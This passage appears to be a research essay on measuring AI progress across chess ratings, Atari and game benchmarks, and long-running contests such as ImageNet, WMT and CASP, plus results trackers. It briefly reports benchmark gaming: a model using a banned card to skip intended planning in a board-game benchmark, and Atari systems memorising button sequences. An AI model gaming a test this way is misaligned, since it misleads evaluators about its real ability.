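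The 189 points from hardware were 30% of the whole gap by one measure and half by another. The gap was 631 points when Stockfish's developers played new versions against old ones, but 379 points on CCRL's list, where many different programs play one another. All the games in the experiment took 30 seconds or less, so the split might differ in slower play.

Self-play generally seems to exaggerate gains. According to the Stockfish developers, version 16 gained up to 50 points over version 15 in head-to-head games. On the Swedish list, version 16's first rating was only 9 points higher. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* recommends checking such contests against a third program. Its title suggests another difficulty with subtraction. If programmers design new programs for big computers, part of the programs' advantage may come from the hardware they usually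 run on.

Forecasters also disagreed about future progress, despite the long record. Regan recounts two forecasts from 1990. Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from experiments that deeper search, without more chess knowledge, would not bring a machine to world championship level "in any foreseeable time". Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues projected that their machine, Deep Thought, could reach a rating of 3400 by searching deeper. Its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, though its strength was far below 3400.

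Grace's own warning about selection matters more for forecasts about other tasks. People notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast, and developers then work to improve their results on those measures. A rate of progress taken from chess is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a task on which nobody ranks performance.

### How ratings drift and compress

A rating describes a program's results against a particular group of opponents. The Baron 3.45 had a rating of 3081 on the Swedish list at the end of 2023 and 2815 on CEGT's. The lists differ in their opponents, hardware, time limits and zero point, so the 266-point gap does not measure a difference in strength.

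Even on one list, a program's rating can change without it playing any new games. *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2022-12-31* (Sandin, 2022) shows Stockfish 13 with a rating of 3574 from 480 games. A year later it still had 480 games, but its rating had fallen to 3569, in line with a 5-point fall in the average rating of its opponents.

Such changes affect estimates of progress. SSDF (2019) rated Stockfish 10 at 3529. In the 2023 list, the same program on the same machine is rated 3502, after 240 more games. Subtracting Stockfish 10's 2019 rating from Stockfish 16's 2023 rating of 3582 gives a gain of 53 points, while the gap between them within the 2023 list is 80. The second figure is better because both ratings come from one calculation with one set of opponents. Some of the drift may be chance, since each rating has a margin of 25 to 50 points. But SSDF had already noticed in 1995 that the gap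 between the top and bottom of its list shrank as programs played more games, and could not fully explain it.

Early ratings are especially unreliable. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* reported the first program rated above 3600, Lc0 0.29.0, at 3610 after 297 games, but noted that more games were needed. By December, after 600 games, its rating was 3586. SSDF advised against attaching any significance to differences of 10 to 20 points. The top rating rose by 57 points from the end of 2019 to the end of 2023, about 14 a year, so a single year's gain in this period was too small to interpret.

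The link between computer and human ratings weakened as programs became stronger. Regan estimates that notable matches between people and computers under standard conditions produced only a few hundred games in forty years. Differences between programs might also matter less against people. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that programs shared the same strengths, such as short-range tactics, and the same weaknesses in strategy. A slightly faster program would then beat a similar rival regularly without gaining as much against people, so the SSDF list would overstate its advantage against them. Lowering every rating by 100 or 200 points would leave the gaps unchanged, so Tomic proposed replacing the 400 in the rating formula with a smaller number for games between computers.

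ChessBase's *Computers vs computers and humans* also found that the strongest computers did worse than expected against people rated more than 100 points below them, but better than expected against players rated above 2600. Raising or lowering all the computers' ratings by the same amount would not correct both errors.

Regan's method needs no common opponents. It compares a player's moves with those of a strong program, Rybka 3, and converts their quality into a rating. By this measure Deep Blue played at 2850 in 1997, with a margin of 190 points, and Kasparov at 2585, with a margin of 260. A program on a mobile phone reached 2905 in 2009. But the method probably stops separating players somewhere below 3100 because it is limited by Rybka's own ability to judge moves, a problem it shares with Manheim's imaginary grandmasters.

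Draws cause a different difficulty because they shrink the rating gap between two programs even when the ratio of wins to losses stays the same. If one program wins twice as often as it loses and no games are drawn, it scores 67%, which means a lead of 120 rating points. If 70% of the games are draws, it wins 20% and loses 10%, so it scores 55% and leads by only 35 points.

Draws may limit how high chess ratings can go. Regan points out that if a program can draw a fixed share of its games against any opponent, no opponent's rating can exceed its own by more than a set amount. If it draws 70% of its games and loses the rest, its opponent scores 65%, a lead of 108 rating points. If it draws 90%, the largest possible lead is 35 points. A perfect player would therefore be rated only slightly above today's best programs if they can already draw most games against it. Grace, in *Time for AI to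 cross the human performance range in chess*, knows of no particular upper bound to chess performance and counts at least 14 years of progress beyond the human level.

By the end of 2023 the top ten entries on the Swedish list were within 30 points of one another. Stockfish 16 had drawn its 40-game matches with both Lc0 and Dragon Komodo 3.3, 20–20. Organisers can reduce the number of draws by choosing sharper starting positions. *The Elite 2023-2* (Banks, 2023) used openings meant to be fair and to produce draws in roughly 70% of games between top programs. The choice of openings partly determines the size of the rating gaps, so a yearly series must keep the openings the same.

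Counting results by pairs of games can help. Testers play each opening twice, with the programs swapping sides, and record which program does better over the two games. Against version 15, Stockfish 16 won up to 12 times as many pairs as it lost, even though its advantage was at most 50 rating points.

### Atari 2600, a shared game with several procedures

Volunteers tested everyone's chess programs, but researchers working on Atari 2600 console games mostly tested their own systems and published the scores. Eckersley and Nasser had to copy the results from tables in papers. By 2017 the systems played most of the games better than people did, but researchers had started the games in different ways, so Eckersley and Nasser labelled the scores by starting method.

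An Atari game responds identically each time if the player presses the same buttons at the same moments, so a system can score well by learning one long sequence of button presses. One remedy, "no-op starts", makes the system do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of each game. This produces a few dozen slightly different beginnings. With "human starts", the system takes over at a point sampled from 100 games by expert players, which may be a situation its own play would never have reached. A system that relies on a memorised sequence will therefore tend to score lower from human starts than from no-op starts.

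Later researchers introduced "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous button press instead of using the new one. This disrupts a memorised sequence throughout the game, not only at the beginning. It also makes exact timing harder, which can lower the score even of a system that has memorised nothing.

The amount of training also differed between systems. A system trained on ten times as many frames as another may score higher even if the other learns faster.

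### General models playing games in 2026

The chess and Atari programs were specialised, but researchers now also test general models on games, often ones the models are unlikely to have seen in training. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam. People then played these versions and helped to correct them. The team released 10% of the games and kept the rest private to limit contamination.

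The 106 human participants each played ten games for two minutes apiece. Seven models played all the games under the same two-minute limit, but the software paused the game once a second while the model decided its next action. Counting the pauses, the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people. Ying and colleagues set the median human score on each game to 100. The best model averaged 8.5, and the differences among the top six models were not statistically significant. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, so the result is a baseline for that time, not a measure of the strongest models now.

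The average is a geometric mean. Any score below 1 is raised to 1, then the 100 scores are multiplied together and the hundredth root is taken. A model that matched the median person on 60 games and scored 1 on the other 40 would average about 16, not 60. If the minimum were 0.1 and the model scored that on the 40 games, its average would be about 6. The tested models scored close to zero on 30 to 40% of the games, so the choice of minimum has a large effect on their averages. Ying and colleagues also plan to keep adding games, so a yearly comparison would need to repeat the original 100 or link the new set to them.

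Scores on a harder game have since risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether models improve with practice at a little-known, card-based board game in which one player explores a wilderness. A model plays the first five days of the game's campaign ten times and may keep notes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two attempts.

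When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in July 2026, models showed little sign of learning and scored well below an expert human. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the best models' average score rose above the median human's, and they occasionally matched the top human performance. The human comparison group consisted of 13 people whose results counted, recruited through the benchmark creators' networks. Each had up to 60 paid hours, compared with two minutes per game in AI GameStore, so the two human medians set very different standards.

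The test procedure changed along with the models, and by late September Epoch AI was using its fourth version. At first the score was the average of the last fifth of a model's attempts, which in a run of ten means the last two. If those two attempts completed 8 and 12 objectives, the average is 10, while taking the better of the two gives 12. Epoch AI also changed when the software condenses a model's earlier history to make room for more. Switching from one setting to the other raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly 3 objectives, and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 points. For a time Epoch AI ran both settings and reported the better result for each model, but it later returned to a single setting for all but the Claude Fable models.

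Epoch AI then banned one card, because GPT-6 Astra and the best human player had both used it to avoid much of the planning that the benchmark was meant to test. It also reran three other recent models without the card. The scores of older models still come from games in which the card was legal, but the ban had no significant effect in tests on several strong models, so the older scores are probably comparable. Astra's published score comes from games without the card, so the rise above the human median does not depend on that trick.

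Outside auditors from Generality Labs praised the game as a test but thought the set-up kept models from learning as much as they could. Epoch AI has since compared runs of ten attempts with runs of two. In July, when the audit took place, the extra attempts either didn't help or made results worse. By October, in one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 5 more objectives with the extra attempts, and other leading models achieved 2 to 3 more.

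This game has a maximum score, unlike chess between programs. The best human has already achieved all 21 objectives, and once a model does so every time, the score cannot show whether its successor is better.

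## Annual contests in vision, speech, translation and protein structure

Unlike chess hobbyists, who could buy a program and test it at home, researchers in image recognition, speech, translation and protein structure seldom had access to each other's systems. They relied on contests in which developers ran their own systems on a shared test and submitted the answers. Several of these contests lasted for many years, and the protein structure contest has now run for 32 years.

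### ImageNet, 2010 to 2017

Researchers at Stanford and other universities ran the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest in labelling photographs, from 2010 to 2017. Entrants had to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, such as "stingray" or "water bottle". The organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), covers the first five years and lists Stanford, the University of North Carolina, Google and Facebook as sponsors.

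The 2015 cycle took about four months, according to dates from the contest's website (ImageNet, 2015) and a sponsor (NVIDIA, 2015). The organisers had prepared the photographs in earlier years by searching the web for each category and paying online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the object. This gave them about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training, 50,000 for practice tests and 100,000 for the final test, whose labels they kept secret.

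In mid-August the organisers opened registration and released the data, and NVIDIA and IBM lent qualifying teams servers with graphics processors. Teams then had three months to train their systems and run them on the test photographs. The submission server accepted entries from 2 November to 13 November and compared each team's labels with the hidden answer key. The organisers announced the results on 10 December. The cycle ended with a workshop at a computer-vision conference, where the most successful and most innovative teams explained their methods.

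A system could give five labels per photograph, and the organisers counted its answer as correct if any of the five matched the key. They allowed five because the key held only one label per picture, and a picture labelled "dog" might also show a lamp. In the first two years they also scored teams on the first label alone and on a measure that penalised near misses less, but all three measures ranked the teams in the same order.

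The winning error rates, for systems trained only on the organisers' data, were:

| Year | Winner | Error | Fall in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.42% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.74% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.66% | 5.1 | 43% |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.57% | 3.1 | 46% |
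| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% |
| 2017 | Momenta and Oxford | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% |

The categories and test photographs stayed the same from 2012, so results from that year onwards can be compared directly. Earlier results are less comparable because the categories changed. In 2011 the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", that have no clear outline. In 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds. Russakovsky and colleagues consider all five years comparable because the dataset stayed about the same size, but a test of the same size can still be harder.

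Participation changed even more. Eleven teams entered in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012. The contest grew to 24 teams in 2013 and 36 in 2014, including some that entered only its other tasks. NEC won in 2010 and did not return in 2011. Xerox won that year with an error only 2.4 points below NEC's, although it had cut its own error by 7.8 points. The median error fell by about 25 points between the two years, from 58.3% to 33.5%, but mostly because weaker teams stayed away. Among the three teams that entered in both years, the median fell by only 8.6 points.

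The famous drop in error in 2012 came from a single entrant, a Toronto team that had trained a large neural network on graphics processors. Without its entry, the winning error would have been 26.2%, slightly worse than the year before. A year later, most teams used the same kind of network.

Chance error was small by comparison. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the test photographs to see how much each score varied, and put Google's 2014 error between 6.40% and 6.92% with 99.9% confidence. The usual standard error formula gives the same range. From 2012 to 2014, each winner's lead over the runner-up was statistically significant.

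The organisers also ran a task called object detection, in which a system has to find every object in a picture and draw a box around it. The winning score almost doubled in one year, from 22.6 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014, but over that year the organisers had added training pictures and allowed entrants to use outside data. Results from a team at the University of Amsterdam show how much each change mattered, because the test pictures stayed the same:

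| Amsterdam's system | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 version | 2013 data | 22.6 |
| 2013 version | 2014 data | 26.3 |
| 2014 version | 2014 data | 32.0 |
| 2014 version | 2014 data plus the labelling task's pictures | 35.4 |

The team gained 12.8 points in total, 5.7 from a better method and 7.1 from more data. A forecaster who had only the first and last scores would have credited the method with more than twice its real contribution.

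Two people tried the labelling task, which gave a rough idea of human performance. One practised on 500 photographs and then got 5.1% wrong on 1,500 test photographs, compared with 6.8% for Google's 2014 system on the same test. The other practised on only 100 and got 12.0% wrong on a smaller sample. Microsoft's winning system in 2015 had a lower error rate than either person. Five of the 1,500 photographs had a wrong label in the answer key, which suggests that the lowest achievable error rate was at least 0.3%. It was probably higher, since about a quarter of the Google system's mistakes were on pictures with several objects, where even a perfect system may not guess which object is in the answer key.

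The contest ended in 2017, when little room for improvement remained. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* continued the series with scores from published papers, which researchers had measured themselves on the 50,000 practice photographs from 2012. Developers had the labels for these photographs, so the series no longer had a hidden test or a neutral scorer. In 2019, other researchers collected new photographs for a retest, and systems scored lower on them.

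### The Baidu submissions of 2015

A hidden answer key protects a test only if entrants can't check their answers against it too often. Between contests, researchers could still use the ImageNet server, with a limit of two submissions a week. On 19 May 2015 the organisers announced that one group had got round the limit by creating several accounts (ImageNet, 2015).

In a fuller notice, ImageNet (2015), the organisers named the Chinese internet company Baidu. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, a Baidu team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit allowed about 48 over the whole period. The organisers noticed on 14 May, after the team had reported its results in a paper.

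They gave two reasons why extra submissions matter. A team can submit many near-identical versions and report whichever scores best by chance, and it can use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further. The first advantage is fairly small on a test of this size. If 200 versions all have a true error rate of 5%, the standard error of each score is 0.07 points, and the best of 200 independent scores would on average be about 0.19 points better than the true rate. Versions of one system make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller still. For comparison, the 2014 winner led by 0.66 points. The second advantage is harder to estimate because it builds up over months of development.

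The organisers said Baidu's results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the company not to submit anything for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for "this mistake" in a message to other entrants. Baidu then held an inquiry and dismissed Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

None of this affected the winning error rates in the table, because the submissions were outside the annual contest. But the server counted submissions by account, and anyone could open another, so a limit on attempts works only if the organisers check who is behind each account.

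### NIST and the common task method

The ImageNet organisers followed an approach from the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, began to pay for regular speech recognition tests run by NIST. In this approach, which researchers call the common task method, a sponsor chooses a task and a metric, and every entrant gets the same training data. A neutral body then scores the entrants' output on new test data, and afterwards the entrants meet to compare methods.

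NIST's *The 1997 Hub-5NE Evaluation Plan* (1997) shows how quickly an evaluation round could be run. The task was to transcribe conversations in Arabic, German, Mandarin and Spanish. NIST planned to send out the recordings on 29 August, collect the results by 19 September, and hold the workshop from 4 to 6 November. It invited any group that found the task worthwhile to take part.

Groups ran the systems on their own computers. For another test that November, NIST told them to send their results in one file by e-mail or file transfer. A dishonest group could have listened to the recordings and corrected its transcripts, so the method depended on short deadlines and trust. The workshop helped too, because groups had to explain to their rivals how they had obtained their scores.

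The metric was the word error rate. NIST lined up each system's transcript with a human one and counted the wrong words $S$, the missing words $D$ and the extra words $I$. With $N$ words in the human transcript, the word error rate is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

A system that gets 60 words wrong, leaves out 30 and adds 10 in a 1,000-word conversation has a word error rate of 10%. In a slide, ISIP, a university speech research group, calls any rate below 10% acceptable but warns that systems typically did two to four times worse in the field than in an evaluation. A system with a 10% error rate in an evaluation could therefore have a rate of 20 to 40% in use.

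DARPA's money got groups to take part in two ways. It paid research groups to develop speech recognition and expected them to enter the tests, where it could see which projects were getting results. It also paid for the recordings and transcripts that everyone used. In the winter of 1993–94, for example, the tests used a contractor's recordings of people reading text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Groups without a contract could enter too, and the data was a large part of the attraction for them.

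The sponsor also decided when to move to a harder task. Speech tests went from newspaper text read aloud to news broadcasts, telephone conversations and then meetings, for which NIST lists a 2007 evaluation. Results for each task cover a few years, but error rates on newspaper text can't be compared with those on telephone calls. NIST ended its meeting evaluations in 2009 but has run other speech tests since.

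Some rounds also limited computing time. The 1998 news broadcast test used three hours of recordings, and one version of the task required systems to finish in less than ten times the length of the recordings.

NIST applied the same method to text search. Its Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, began in 1992 with DARPA's support and about 25 groups, and was still running in the mid-2020s. NIST staff wrote new search requests each year, and each system returned a ranked list of documents for every request. Assessors then read the documents near the top of the lists and marked which were relevant. Developers could not have seen the answers beforehand, because the assessors made these judgments only after the systems had run.

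The requests were harder in some years than in others, so the yearly scores alone could not show progress. To correct for this, a group at Cornell University kept the version of its search program, SMART, from each of the first eight years and ran all eight on every year's requests. On the same requests, the later versions were roughly twice as effective as the first. This is the anchor method from educational testing, applied to a single developer's system. It would be harder to apply to a whole field, because every group would have to keep its old programs working.

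A much better system tested on old requests years later might lose points for finding relevant documents that no assessor had read. The assessors read only documents that some system at the time had ranked highly, and the scoring treated all others as irrelevant.

### Machine translation at WMT

WMT, an annual conference that began as a workshop, has run a translation contest since 2006. University and company researchers organise it, and European Union research projects paid for much of the early work. In 2016, 24 institutions entered 102 systems in its main task, which covered twelve translation directions, such as English to Czech.

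Each year the organisers collect recent texts, which for a long time were mainly news articles, and have professionals translate them. Entrants receive only the originals and have about a week to return their translations. New texts defend well against contamination, because a system can't have been trained on articles published after it was built. But they also make each year's test different from the last.

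The organisers rely on human judges because a sentence can have many good translations. For about a decade, the judges ranked up to five translations of a sentence at a time. Entrants did much of this work, contributing hours of judging without knowing which system had produced each translation. Such a ranking shows which system people prefer, but it stays the same if every system improves equally.

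In 2017 WMT switched to scores from 0 to 100. This could have made comparison across years possible, except that some judges are stricter than others. The organisers therefore converted each score $x$ to

$$z = \frac{x - m}{d}$$

where $m$ is the average of all the scores that judge gave and $d$ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they vary. This removes the effect of strictness, and it also removes progress. If a judge gives three systems 60, 65 and 70 one year, and improved versions 70, 75 and 80 the next, the average rises from 65 to 75 and the converted scores do not change at all. The original scores do show a gain of 10 points, but that could also mean that the texts were easier or the judges more generous.

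WMT also publishes automatic scores, such as BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a professional one. These scores need no judges, but they depend heavily on the text and on the professional translator's wording, so a BLEU score of 30 one year is not comparable with a score of 33 the next year either.

The contest did have something close to an anchor, because the organisers regularly included the output of public translation websites, under names such as "Online-A". But the companies behind these websites kept improving them. If a new entrant's lead over Online-A shrinks, the website may have improved faster. A stored system that translated every year's texts would have been a fixed point, as long as the same judges scored old and new output together.

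### Protein structure at CASP

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Entrants in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, try to predict that shape from the order of the amino acids. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded the contest in 1994 (*AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker*). It has taken place every two years since, and both founders still sit on the organising committee.

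CASP needs a steady supply of proteins whose structures nobody has published. Experimental laboratories give it the sequences of proteins whose structures they have just determined or expect to determine soon. For the 2024 round, 56 laboratories in 15 countries offered 103 structures, according to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*. The predictors work from the sequence alone, and the assessors who compare the predictions with the experimental results don't know who made each prediction, as *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* explains.

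The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026) sets out the rules for the latest round. Anyone may enter, but assessors may not compete in the part they assess, and teams that don't describe their methods can't speak at the conference. The organisers released proteins from late April to the end of July. The Center's *CASP17 in numbers* (2026) lists 269 registered groups, including 74 automatic servers.

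The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has paid for much of the work of organising CASP. NIH's grant record *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* lists an award of $638,990 for 2023, within a project that ran from 2012 to 2025. This is a small sum for a contest of its size, because entrants pay for their own research and the laboratories would have determined most of the structures anyway.

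Every CASP round uses different proteins, so assessors have to separate better predictions from easier targets. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13*, on the 2018 round, explains that CASP scores large proteins in parts, and that whether two neighbouring parts count as one depends partly on whether any predictor got their relative position right. As predictors improve, the parts grow larger and harder to predict, which hides some of the improvement.

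For a long time, assessors judged how difficult a protein was to predict by its templates, which are known structures of related proteins that a predictor can copy. In *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) compared the accuracy of predictions with the accuracy possible from the single best template. The 2018 assessors calculated difficulty partly from how much of the protein a template covered.

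In 2020, according to *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14*, assessors sorted proteins into easy, medium and hard, based partly on templates and partly on how well the predictors had done. The second criterion is a poor basis for measuring progress, because if predictors learn to predict a kind of protein well, it moves from "hard" to "easy", and the average score within each class may hardly change.

By 2024, templates had lost most of their value as a measure of difficulty because neural networks could do without them. In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead measured difficulty using ColabFold, a free program built on Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 that had entered the contest in both 2022 and 2024. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the prediction fits the experimental structure.

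| Average score on single proteins | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best group | 71.6 | 77.4 | +5.8 |
| ColabFold | 64.7 | 72.2 | +7.5 |

The best group's score rose by 5.8 points, but ColabFold's rose by 1.7 points more than that, so the 2024 proteins were probably easier. The difference does not necessarily mean that the best group got worse, because easier proteins leave less room to beat ColabFold.

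Yuan and colleagues therefore paired each 2024 protein with one from 2022 on which ColabFold had scored about the same. ColabFold averaged 72.1 and 72.2 on the paired sets. The best prediction from any group averaged 80.8 in 2022 and 81.0 in 2024, a difference well within chance ($p = 0.92$). Matching had reduced an apparent gain of almost 6 points to 0.2. They also drew many random samples of the 2022 proteins, weighted to match the difficulty of the 2024 set. In about a third of the comparable samples, the 2022 predictions were better than those of 2024.

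However, ColabFold's developers updated its databases and its version of AlphaFold 2 between the two rounds. If these updates improved ColabFold, the 2024 proteins were harder than its scores suggest, and the real progress was somewhat larger. The assessors could have checked this by running the 2022 version again.

Progress was less clear for protein complexes, in which several chains fit together. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used the same two methods with a score from 0 to 1. In the paired sets, the score of the best predictions rose from 0.67 to 0.72, which was not statistically significant. But very few of the weighted samples from 2022 beat the 2024 result, and the assessors concluded that progress had been moderate. They thought that much of it came from AlphaFold 3 and from groups generating many more candidate structures,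 and worried that CASP was becoming "a competition of scale". CASP sets no computing budget, so its scores reflect both better methods and greater effort.

For complexes of antibodies with their targets, each round had only eight cases, too few for pairing. From 2022 to 2024, the best group's average fell from 0.50 to 0.47, while ColabFold's fell from 0.21 to 0.05, which suggests that the 2024 cases were much harder. Zhang and colleagues also checked two of the best groups from 2022 that entered again with improved methods. Each had produced acceptable predictions for five of the eight complexes in 2022, but in 2024 one group managed one and the other two. The new leader managed five. If the two returning groups had not got worse, the new leader had made real progress, though eight cases are too few to be sure.

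Large advances are clear without such careful adjustment. Groups produced at least one successful prediction for 31% of the complexes in 2020 and for 90% in 2022. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 call for targets* lists three such jumps: in 2018 predictors got the overall fold of most proteins right for the first time, in 2020 many predictions were about as accurate as experiments, and in 2022 the big gains were in complexes. Progress had largely stalled by 2014, and it slowed again in 2024. A straight line drawn through any two or three rounds would have given a wrong forecast for the next.

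CASP responded to the latest slowdown by concentrating its 2026 round on areas where neural networks still do badly, such as antibodies, RNA and very large proteins. Average scores may fall as a result, so where possible the assessors will also apply the previous round's criteria. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including the overall score for single proteins. As with WMT, forecasters can't tell from a first place how much better the predictions were than two years earlier.

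### Conditions for lasting

These contests show that organisers can keep a shared test going for decades and persuade competing developers to take it. In each contest, someone other than the entrants set the test and organised the scoring, although entrants did much of the judging at WMT. Entrants could not see the answers in advance, and the results led to a meeting or publication that researchers valued. The contests differed more in their funding and test items than in these conditions.

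| Contest | Test items | Main support | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The same photographs from 2012 | Universities and technology companies | 2010–2017 |
| NIST speech tests | New recordings, often for a harder task | DARPA, which also funded many entrants | Late 1980s to 2009 |
| TREC | New search requests every year | NIST and DARPA | Since 1992 |
| WMT | New texts every year | EU projects and entrants' own work | Since 2006 |
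| CASP | New proteins every round | US National Institutes of Health | Since 1994 |

ImageNet used the same photographs for six years and had the cleanest series of results of the five contests, but also the shortest run. The fixed photographs may explain why it ended so soon, but ImageNet also lacked a long-term public sponsor, and its organisers wanted to stop. They could have moved on to harder tasks when systems mastered the old one, as CASP did when predictors had largely solved the structures of single proteins. One short-lived contest is therefore not enough evidence that a contest needs new test items to last.

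PASCAL VOC, the contest that ImageNet was modelled on, raises the same problem. It started in 2005 with hidden answers, a yearly workshop and European funding, and ended in 2012. That year its leading organiser, Mark Everingham, died and the funding for the research network behind it was about to run out, and either might have been enough to end the contest.

The choice of cases also introduces bias, because researchers remember and write about the contests that succeeded. Other contests may have had secret tests, public money and workshops but still closed after two or three rounds because they lacked entrants or people willing to run them. Finding out which conditions matter most would require comparing those failures with the successes. Until someone does this, organisers who want a contest to last have no good evidence for leaving out any of the conditions that the successful contests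 share.

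## Series compiled from results that developers publish

The compilers of a tracker collect scores that developers have already published, sort them by benchmark and date, and plot the best ones. They run no tests themselves, so they don't need the fresh test items, neutral scorers and yearly meeting that a contest requires. A tracker therefore needs few resources and can cover hundreds of tasks, but it can only include what developers chose to measure and publish.

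### EFF's AI Progress Measurement

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, built a tracker of the best results on machine-learning benchmarks because it could find no good single source for them. It wanted to know which kinds of AI it would soon have to deal with in law and policy. Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser wrote the tracker as a public notebook, a web page that combines text, code and charts. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, supported the work.

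Eckersley and Nasser listed both problems that had metrics and measurements and problems that had no metric yet, showing readers where measurement was missing. They merged data from eight earlier collections, including Rodrigo Benenson's list of computer-vision results, Gabriel Synnaeve's list of speech-recognition results and the Swedish chess ratings. They filled gaps in these collections with scores copied from papers.

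Copying published results requires a rule for matching scores to dates, because researchers often post a paper and later revise it with better scores. Suppose a paper reports 70% in January and its November revision reports 75%. A compiler who enters 75% with the January date makes 5 points of progress appear ten months too early. Eckersley and Nasser told contributors to pair the first date with the first scores, but admitted that they had not checked this for their first 100 or so entries. The notebook still lists more than 30 object-detection results that its software found on Benenson's site but skipped.

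The people running the EFF project said there were "a tiny number of us" and hoped that a coalition of organisations would eventually run it. The project was active only in 2017, and EFF now keeps the page for historical interest. Starting a tracker takes little work, but maintaining it requires someone to read new papers every month.

### Papers with Code

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor spread this work over many people through their website Papers with Code, a wiki of machine-learning papers and their code launched in July 2018. Each leaderboard ranked the published scores for one combination of task, dataset and metric, such as image classification on ImageNet measured by accuracy. CodeSOTA is intended to replace the wiki, and its *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) reports that the wiki had 9,327 benchmarks and 79,817 papers at its peak.

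Systems on the same leaderboard could still differ in test procedure or training data. The AI Index, which linked to the site's ImageNet leaderboard in 2019, plotted systems trained on extra images separately from the rest.

Facebook, now Meta, bought Papers with Code in December 2019 and promised to keep it neutral, open and free. In late July 2025 Meta closed the site without notice. Visitors first saw error messages and were later redirected to a page of popular papers on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, Arnaud describes searching there for datasets uploaded to the old site and finding neither the datasets nor any announcement.

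Copies of the leaderboards survive, but according to the course provider Coursera, they contain no results added since July 2025. If a forecaster plots them, progress on thousands of benchmarks will appear to stop in the same month.

In June 2026 an engineer at Hugging Face began to rebuild the site. AI agents read the papers and draw up the leaderboards, and the engineer checks the results. The first entries came from prominent papers that the engineer already knew held top scores. This method restores a list of records quickly, but it can't show how good a typical system is, and it may miss a record in an obscure paper. The eleven-month gap can still be filled because published papers keep their dates, whereas a contest that skips a year can't be held retroactively.

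### How many benchmarks the AI Index has kept

The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University, has lasted longer than either tracker. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition. The individual benchmarks in it have been much shorter-lived. The technical performance chapter of the 2019 edition tracked scores on 11 benchmarks, counting different versions or parts of the same benchmark as one.

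| Benchmark in 2019 | Task | In the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Labelling photographs | Line in a summary chart |
| VQA | Answering questions about pictures | Line in a summary chart |
| SuperGLUE | Understanding English text | Line in a summary chart |
| SQuAD | Answering questions about a passage | Line in a summary chart |
| GLUE | Understanding English text, easier version | Absent |
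| ARC | School science questions | Absent |
| CIFAR-10 | Generating pictures | Absent |
| Cityscapes | Outlining objects in street scenes | Absent |
| ActivityNet | Finding activities in videos | Absent |
| Intento's translation test | Commercial translation | Absent |
| Omniglot | Learning new written characters | Absent |

Four of the 11 tests still appear in the 2026 edition, but only as lines in one chart. None has its own section, though 33 other tests do. Readers cannot rely on names to tell which tests continued. The 2026 edition covers ARC-AGI-2, which is unrelated to the science questions called ARC. Its section headed "MMLU" reports scores on the harder MMLU-Pro, where accuracy is typically 16 to 33% lower. A forecaster who follows a heading from one edition to another could mistake a change of test for a fall in ability.

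Stanford had good reasons to replace old tests. GLUE came out in May 2018, and systems passed the score of non-expert people in June 2019. Its harder successor, SuperGLUE, came out in May 2019, and within five months Google's best system scored 88.9, compared with 89.8 for people. Readers who want to know what AI can do this year learn little from such tests. But replacing them leaves forecasters with many short series and few long ones.

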